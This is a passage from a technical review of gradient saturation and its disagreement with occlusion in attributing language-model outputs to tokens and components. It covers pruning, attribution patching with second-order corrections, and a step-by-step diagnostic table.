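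Saturation may not be responsible for that harm. As a control, Mishra scored the heads on the answer tokens with the reasoning removed from the context. The loss on those tokens was then well above zero, so the target was no longer saturated, but pruning by these scores was just as harmful. The two smaller models scored 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than when pruned by reasoning tokens. Before running the experiment, Mishra also predicted that pruning would do more harm to models with more concentrated scores, but the results from the four models did not support this. The study therefore shows that the answer-token loss is flat and that its ranking is a poor guide to pruning, but scoring the wrong tokens could explain the poor ranking without any saturation.

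### Cases from transformer language models

Documented cases of misleading saliency maps for individual tokens in transformers appear to be rare. The closest case concerns longer stretches of a prompt. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that insert values, such as a user's query, into a prompt template and then use the model's output. Security software for such programs must identify which inserted values affected the output.

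In one documented case, a prompt contains a query and a delimiter. The query determines a short decision, which the model produces with near certainty, and the delimiter has no effect on the decision. Gradient methods fail to identify the query, as do methods based on Fisher information, which measures how far small input changes shift the predicted distribution. Attention-based methods identify the query but also highlight the delimiter, because the model attends to the delimiter without using it.

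Xu and colleagues attribute the missed query to the factor 1 − p, which appears in both kinds of sensitivity score and is near zero when the model is confident. In one in five of their Qwen3-8B outputs, the model left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

This factor does not change the ranking of the query and the delimiter, but it causes an error here because each method reports an input only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. When the model is confident, every score can fall below the threshold, even the score of the input that determined the output. A disagreement about the size of the scores can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion even when the ranking within the prompt is right.

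The larger evaluation covers four models and 19,672 pairs of inserted value and output from open-source programs. The reference labels record whether the output visibly reflects the inserted value, not how removing the value affects the output. On the most confident outputs, the Fisher score trailed Xu and colleagues' own attention-based method by 19 to 34 points.

Removing one value at a time also failed when the prompt contained the same content twice. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, this removal test scored between 54.0 and 68.8 at separating used values from unused ones, while the paper's method scored at least 99.0. The paper's method learned from labelled examples and the removal test did not, which explains some of the gap but not why the removal test scored so close to chance.

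Several other recent papers claim that the problem exists without documenting a case. *GrAInS* lists saturation as a known weakness of plain gradients. *GAUGE* (2026), which covers multimodal classifiers, cites it as a reason to explain logits instead of log-probabilities. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* supports its claim about flat regions with a toy function instead of a language model.

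For the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), with a baseline of (−1, −1), the output is zero at both points and everywhere between them, so the gradient and integrated gradients are zero. Occlusion is also zero, because moving either input to its baseline leaves the output at zero. The output changes only if an input increases well beyond its actual value. The example therefore shows that the function can respond to a new input, but it doesn't show that the methods missed the effect of a token that is present.

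HETA includes a token-level test on transformers. Each of its 2,000 texts joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the attribution on the story. IG scored between −0.41 and −0.28 on four models, which would mean it favoured the irrelevant story. HETA reports no measurement of flatness with these scores, so saturation is only one possible reason for them.

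The scores are also doubtful. According to the test's description, the attributions in each text sum to 1. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score could not exceed 1, yet the reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10.

A final case shows why a mismatch between gradients and ablation is not enough to diagnose saturation. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For each of 20 attention heads and neuron blocks, Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights with the accuracy lost by removing it. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting models, it was −0.18.

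Many of the misranked components had large gradients and little effect when removed, the opposite of what saturation produces. In the sorting models, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that they back one another up. Other components, mostly in the last layer, had small gradients and large effects when removed, as saturated components would. But gradients were smaller throughout that layer, and Ye did not test whether any component was in a flat region.

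## How much disagreement saturation explains, and how to test for it

Several studies have measured how often gradient and perturbation methods disagree on text models. They did not measure how flat each output was, so the share of disagreement caused by saturation is unknown. Some of their results suggest that other causes matter at least as much.

### Measured agreement on text models

Krishna and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They explained an LSTM trained on the news dataset AG_News and compared the 11 highest-ranked words from each pair of methods. Rank agreement, the share of words that both methods put in exactly the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is strict, since moving a whole list down by one place reduces it to zero. Feature agreement, which only requires a word to appear on both lists,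 reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient × input. Gradient methods generally agreed better with one another than with other methods. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would any other weakness that gradient methods share.

Agreement also depends on the model and the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) compares LIME, integrated gradients (IG), three related methods and attention weights, and reports low agreement overall, particularly for a transformer and for tasks with two input texts. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports different correlations for DistilBERT (a small transformer) than for a bidirectional LSTM. Some of its attribution methods correlated strongly, mainly on single-text tasks. Low agreement on transformers is compatible with saturation, but transformers also have more interactions between tokens, which make the methods disagree even without a flat region.

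*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) contradicts the finding that gradient methods agree well with one another. Every pair that included IG or gradient × input was in the group with the lowest agreement. Saturation is unlikely to explain this grouping, because the plain gradient and gradient × input use the gradient at the same point, so flatness affects both, and IG should be affected least. IG and gradient × input differ from the plain gradient in that both multiply by the token's displacement from a baseline.

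Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five attribution methods, including gradient × input and occlusion, in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. They used a transformer text encoder with about 400 million parameters to sort medical abstracts into five categories without further training. For one correctly classified abstract in each category, they took the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores from each method. The Jaccard index for two of these lists is the number of tokens on both divided by the number on either.

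| Category | Share of the category's abstracts classified correctly | Gradient × input and occlusion | Average over all ten pairs of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 85.7% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| General | 6.0% | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Gradient × input and occlusion had an average index of 0.29, which means that two lists of 20 distinct tokens would share nine. Two such lists drawn at random from a 200-token abstract would share about two.

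Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement rises with the model's certainty, whereas saturation should lower it on confident predictions. But they measure certainty by accuracy over 1,000 abstracts per category, not by the model's probability for the abstract they explained. Agreement between gradient × input and occlusion also did not fall in the general category, where average agreement across all pairs of methods was lowest.

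If flat gradients were the main cause of disagreement, occlusion should agree better with other perturbation methods than with gradient × input. It did not, with an average index of 0.25 with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.23 with LIME. Five abstracts are too few to establish a difference this small, but they give no sign that gradients are the outlier. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues also applied gradient × input to a logit with an implicit zero baseline, but occlusion to a probability with a mask token, so some disagreement would have occurred even in a model with no flat regions.

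*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) comes closest to sorting examples by confidence. It calls a training example easy if the model classified it correctly in all five passes through the data, ambiguous if it did so two or three times, and hard if it never did. Saliency methods agreed poorly on the easy examples. In the model trained without regularisation, gradients were also smaller when confidence was higher. The paper hypothesises that easy examples contain so much corroborating evidence that the output barely responds to perturbations, which harms gradient methods.

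Smaller gradients alone would not explain the poor agreement, because the study measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which does not change when confidence scales all of an example's gradients by the same factor. Redundant evidence in the input is a better explanation, because it can change the tokens' relative scores. But redundancy can also make occlusion miss important tokens, since the remaining tokens still support the prediction. Poor agreement on easy examples therefore does not show that the gradient is the method at fault.

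Most tokens in a long response hardly matter, which further complicates comparisons on current language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares IG with token ablation in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token from ten randomly chosen responses. The paper suggests that noise may have more influence there because most attribution scores are low. The two methods can therefore agree well on the few tokens that drive the prediction even when their correlation over all tokens is low.

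### What saturation predicts

If gradient × input and occlusion use the same target score and baseline, and the output is flat around the actual input in one token's direction, the gradient understates the absolute effect of removing that token. This flatness cannot make the gradient overstate the effect, so a gradient score larger than the token's occlusion score has another cause, such as a function that is steep at the input and levels off towards the baseline.

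Normalising the scores can hide this pattern. In the earlier example, σ(12x₁ − 6) + 0.2x₂, gradient × input gives 0.030 for token 1 and 0.200 for token 2, while occlusion gives 0.995 and 0.200. Both methods are right about token 2. If software rescales each set of scores to sum to 1, token 2's share is 87% under gradient × input and 17% under occlusion. The gradient then appears to overstate token 2, although the only error is in token 1's score.

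Ranks and top-20 lists lose the same information. A better test of the prediction is to plot each token's unnormalised gradient score against its occlusion score. Saturated tokens have a large occlusion score and a gradient score near zero. Points scattered evenly on both sides of the diagonal suggest noise or different settings.

### Other causes of disagreement

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices: how a method represents missing features, what reference it uses, which path it follows, how it perturbs the input and how it passes credit through the network. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. Some disagreement would therefore remain in a model that never saturated. Several causes can look like saturation:

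- Noisy gradients vary sharply between nearby inputs. For f = x + 0.02 sin(200x), the slope swings between −3 and 5, although moving x from 0 to 1 always changes f by about 1. SmoothGrad, the method in *GrAInS* that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives an average slope of almost exactly 1 here if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The same noise raises the slope of σ(12x − 6) at x = 1 only from 0.030 to 0.035, because nearly all the copies are still on the plateau.
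- Cancellation occurs when a token's effects along different routes nearly offset each other, as in the neurons that Kramár and colleagues examined.
- Different baselines can produce disagreement even in a linear model. Suppose a token contributes 2 to the output, and a mask token in its place would contribute 1.5. Gradient × input with a zero baseline gives 2, while occlusion with the mask gives 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings gives 0.5 as well.
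- Unnatural inputs, which can inflate an occlusion score, are a general weakness of perturbation methods according to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey.
- Software can combine the dimensions of an embedding in different ways. Take a token with two dimensions, both equal to 1, and an output of 3u − 3v. Removing the token changes nothing, and the dot product of gradient and embedding is 3 − 3 = 0. But the length of the gradient is 4.2, so a map that shows gradient lengths would highlight the token.

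Matching the baseline and taking the dot product cost almost nothing and rule out two of these causes before any test for saturation.

### How large the error of a linear estimate is

Attribution patching makes for a cleaner comparison than token attribution, because the gradient estimate and the exact patch use the same target score and the same displacement. Zhang and Wang studied how far the two differ for individual components. When a patch changes an activation from a to a + δ, the error in the estimated change of the target score M is

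E = [M(a + δ) − M(a)] − ∇M · δ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the matrix of second derivatives at a, and Φ is the remainder beyond second order. If the second derivatives change at a rate of at most L₃ along the patch, then |Φ| ≤ L₃|δ|³/6. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from three points along each patch, and with that estimate the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

H is far too large to compute, but the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, requires only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass computes by differentiating ∇M · δ. Adding this term to the linear estimate takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone. The reliability score R mentioned earlier is the size of this term divided by the size of the linear estimate.

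R can be computed without an exact patch, and when Φ is small it is close to the error as a fraction of the linear estimate. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of R = 0.3 flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those with a relative error above one half. Only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had such an error, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low R is therefore good evidence that the linear estimate is usable, so exact runs are mainly needed for components with a high R.

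#### Results in models of up to 9 billion parameters

The experiments covered five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. The table below gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step column shows Zhang and Wang's multi-step variant. IG here moves one head at a time and leaves the others fixed.

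| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
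| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

Zhang and Wang did not run IG on the two largest models because it would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task. The correction nearly eliminated the error for two of the three models on the task of choosing between names, but it made little difference on factual questions. It worked better for typical heads than for the most important ones. Across all heads, a single correction cut the median error by 72% to 90%, depending on the model.

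The remaining errors on factual questions are hard to explain. When only one head changes, IG converges to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But for Pythia-410M on names, the error was 18.5% with 35 steps, no better than with 10. Either the steep parts of the path are extremely narrow, or the gradient calculation and the exact patch replaced slightly different things. Until this is clear, the experiments cannot show how much of the error comes from nonlinearity, let alone saturation.

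The effect on rankings is smaller still. Zhang and Wang compared how attribution patching and exact patching order the heads, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, so the methods ordered between 68% and 86% of pairs alike. For Llama-3.1-8B on names, τ was 0.41. A single correction changed τ by at most 0.015 in the models where they tried it.

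Individual heads near the top of the ranking moved further. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, which ranks seventh of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 had indicated the problem. Saturation would produce an underestimate of this size. Zhang and Wang attribute it to a nonlinear interaction between the head's function and the swapped name, but they do not identify a flat region.

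The corrections also improved circuits. In five of six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the five-step version beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the names task, where EAP-IG recovered much more of the model's performance than the five-step version did.

#### Blaming a single saturated layer

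If a neuron's own activation function f caused the error in its score, the local term ½f″(u)δ², where u is the function's input, should predict that error. Zhang and Wang found that correcting with this term gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. This fits the earlier observation that a neuron's local curvature hardly correlates with the curvature of the whole network's response.

A saturated attention head on a token's route to the output is not enough to explain that token's low gradient score, because the token's influence passes through many later functions and the error may arise in any of them or in their combination. A network can also have a flat response to a token even if no single function looks saturated.

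These measurements concern curvature at one point, though, and deep inside a plateau both the slope and the curvature are close to zero. Low local curvature therefore does not rule out a function as a source of error, and the weak correlation does not show how often individual plateaus cause errors.

An analyst can get better evidence by recomputing one function exactly, keeping the linear approximation everywhere else, and measuring how much of the gap closes. The softmax correction in AtP* works this way, and it recovered many of the queries and keys that attribution patching had missed. Zhang and Wang regard such local corrections as incomplete. In their test on attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they patched the heads' outputs, which come after each head's own softmax, so the test gives little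 evidence about queries and keys, which Kramár and colleagues designed the softmax correction to handle.

Changing the target score can show whether the output softmax causes the disagreement. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error of attribution patching was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for both the probability and the log-probability. Most of the error was thus present before the softmax. The errors for probability and log-probability matched because the patches changed the probability too little for the logarithm's curvature to matter, so these neurons do not test what happens when a patch crosses a plateau.

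#### The correction on a plateau

A single sigmoid illustrates that case. Let M = σ(a), and let the patch move a from 6 to −6, so δ = −12. At a = 6, the slope is 0.00247 and the second derivative is −0.00245.

| Estimate | Change in M |
|---|---|
| Linear | −0.030 |
| One correction | −0.206 |
| Two steps | −1.559 |
| Three steps | −0.869 |
| Five steps | −0.991 |
| Exact | −0.995 |

The reliability score R is about 6, which flags the linear estimate as unreliable, but a single correction recovers only a fifth of the true change. R is high because the slope and the second derivative are almost the same size far out on a sigmoid. This makes R about half the size of the move, no matter how flat the function is.

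Adding a few steps does not steadily improve the estimate. With two steps, one of them starts exactly where the sigmoid is steepest, and the estimate overshoots. The bound on Φ is too loose to predict this, since it allows an error of up to 36 for a quantity that cannot change by more than 1. Similarly, for Pythia-410M on names, a single correction more than doubled the error, but five steps brought it below that of attribution patching.

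Replacing a token and rerunning the model (occlusion) gives the exact effect in one forward pass, whereas five steps take ten backward passes. Occlusion is therefore the better check for a few suspicious tokens. The second-order correction is more useful for thousands of internal components, because the same two backward passes cover all of them.

When a ReLU is inactive, its slope and second derivative are both exactly zero, so the correction adds nothing and R is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang automatically treat a linear estimate of zero as unreliable, which catches this case but also flags every component that truly has no effect.

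### Testing a particular disagreement

The three-token attention example shows how to examine a disagreement in practice. Its target is the logit

z = 5A · σ(10B − 2) + C

with every token at 1 and every baseline at 0. Gradient × input gives token B a score of 0.017, and occlusion gives it 4.40.

1. Match the settings. Use the same target score and the same baseline for both methods, take the dot product of gradient and displacement, and keep the signs and the original units. If the disagreement disappears, saturation was not the cause. Here the settings already match.

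2. Plot the output as the token moves towards its baseline, with all other tokens at their actual values. About ten forward passes are enough for a first look. The slope at the start of this curve determines gradient × input, and the total drop is the occlusion score.

| Position of token B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | 6.00 | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.40 | 3.50 | 1.60 |

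The output hardly moves until B is more than halfway to its baseline, so it is flat around the actual input. For tokens A and C, the curve is a straight line, and gradient and perturbation attribution agree. The embedding of a mask token or a neutral word is a better end point than zero, because normalisation can compress most of the change into the last part of a path to zero. The curve cannot show why the output is flat, because cancelling routes can produce the same flat start as a saturated function. Telling the two apart requires blocking some routes or recomputing one function exactly.

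3. Change the target score. If the target was a probability, repeat both methods with the log-odds. A gap that closes came from the output softmax. One that persists comes from inside the network or from competition among the rival tokens, and a logit difference with the rival that gains most when the token is removed can distinguish the two. In the example, the target is already a logit, so the flatness must be inside the network.

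The rival token must be chosen carefully. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained wrong answers using the logit difference between the first wrong token and a rival. They accepted a rival only if substituting it put the model back on a correct course and its logit was more than 1 below the wrong token's. They found suitable pairs for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They set this threshold partly because running a model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can shift logits by about 0.5. Gradient and occlusion scores should therefore come from runs at the same precision.

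4. Compute IG and its completeness gap. If the gap is large, add steps before interpreting the scores. Exact IG gives 3.94 to token A, 1.06 to B and 1.00 to C, and these sum to the full change of 6.00. The rise in B's score from 0.017 to 1.06 confirms that its influence lies elsewhere on the path. IG still gives B much less than occlusion does, because it divides the joint effect of A and B between them.

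5. Remove tokens in pairs. This step matters most when occlusion and gradient × input are both low, since neither can detect redundancy. Good candidates are repeated facts and tokens with a high IG score but a low occlusion score. Ten candidates make 45 pairs. If a fact appears three or more times, remove all the copies together. In the example, removing A and B together lowers z by 5.0, while removing them separately lowers it by 5.0 and 4.4. The joint effect is smaller than the sum, so the tokens depend on each other and neither can replace the other.

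The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern. The target score and the baseline match in every row except those about different settings. "Curve" means the plot from step 2.

| Gradient × input | Occlusion | Further evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero for every token | Much larger, in the same order | Gap closes in log-odds | Saturated output softmax |
| Near zero for one token | Large | Curve starts flat and then drops; recomputing one function exactly closes the gap | Saturation inside the network |
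| Near zero for one token | Large | Curve starts flat; blocking one layer's gradient produces a large score | Cancelling routes |
| Near zero in log-odds | Large | Gap closes for the logit difference with one rival | A rival token that the prompt currently suppresses |
| Near zero | Near zero | Removing two or more tokens together has a large effect | Redundancy |
| Near zero | Near zero | No joint removal has an effect | Unimportant token |
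| Too large | Smaller | Curve is steep at first and then levels off | Flat region near the baseline, or double counting in a product |
| Changes erratically with small noise | Stable | Averaging over noise closes the gap | Noisy gradients |
| Stable | Changes with the replacement token | A more natural replacement closes the gap | Unnatural input |
| Differs from occlusion even where the curve is straight | Any | Matching the baseline or taking the dot product closes the gap | Different settings |
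| Near zero, and IG is also near zero | Large | Completeness gap is large | Too few steps in IG |
| Near zero, and IG is also near zero | Large | Completeness gap is small and stays small with more steps | IG's path misses the token's effect, as in min(x₁, x₂) |
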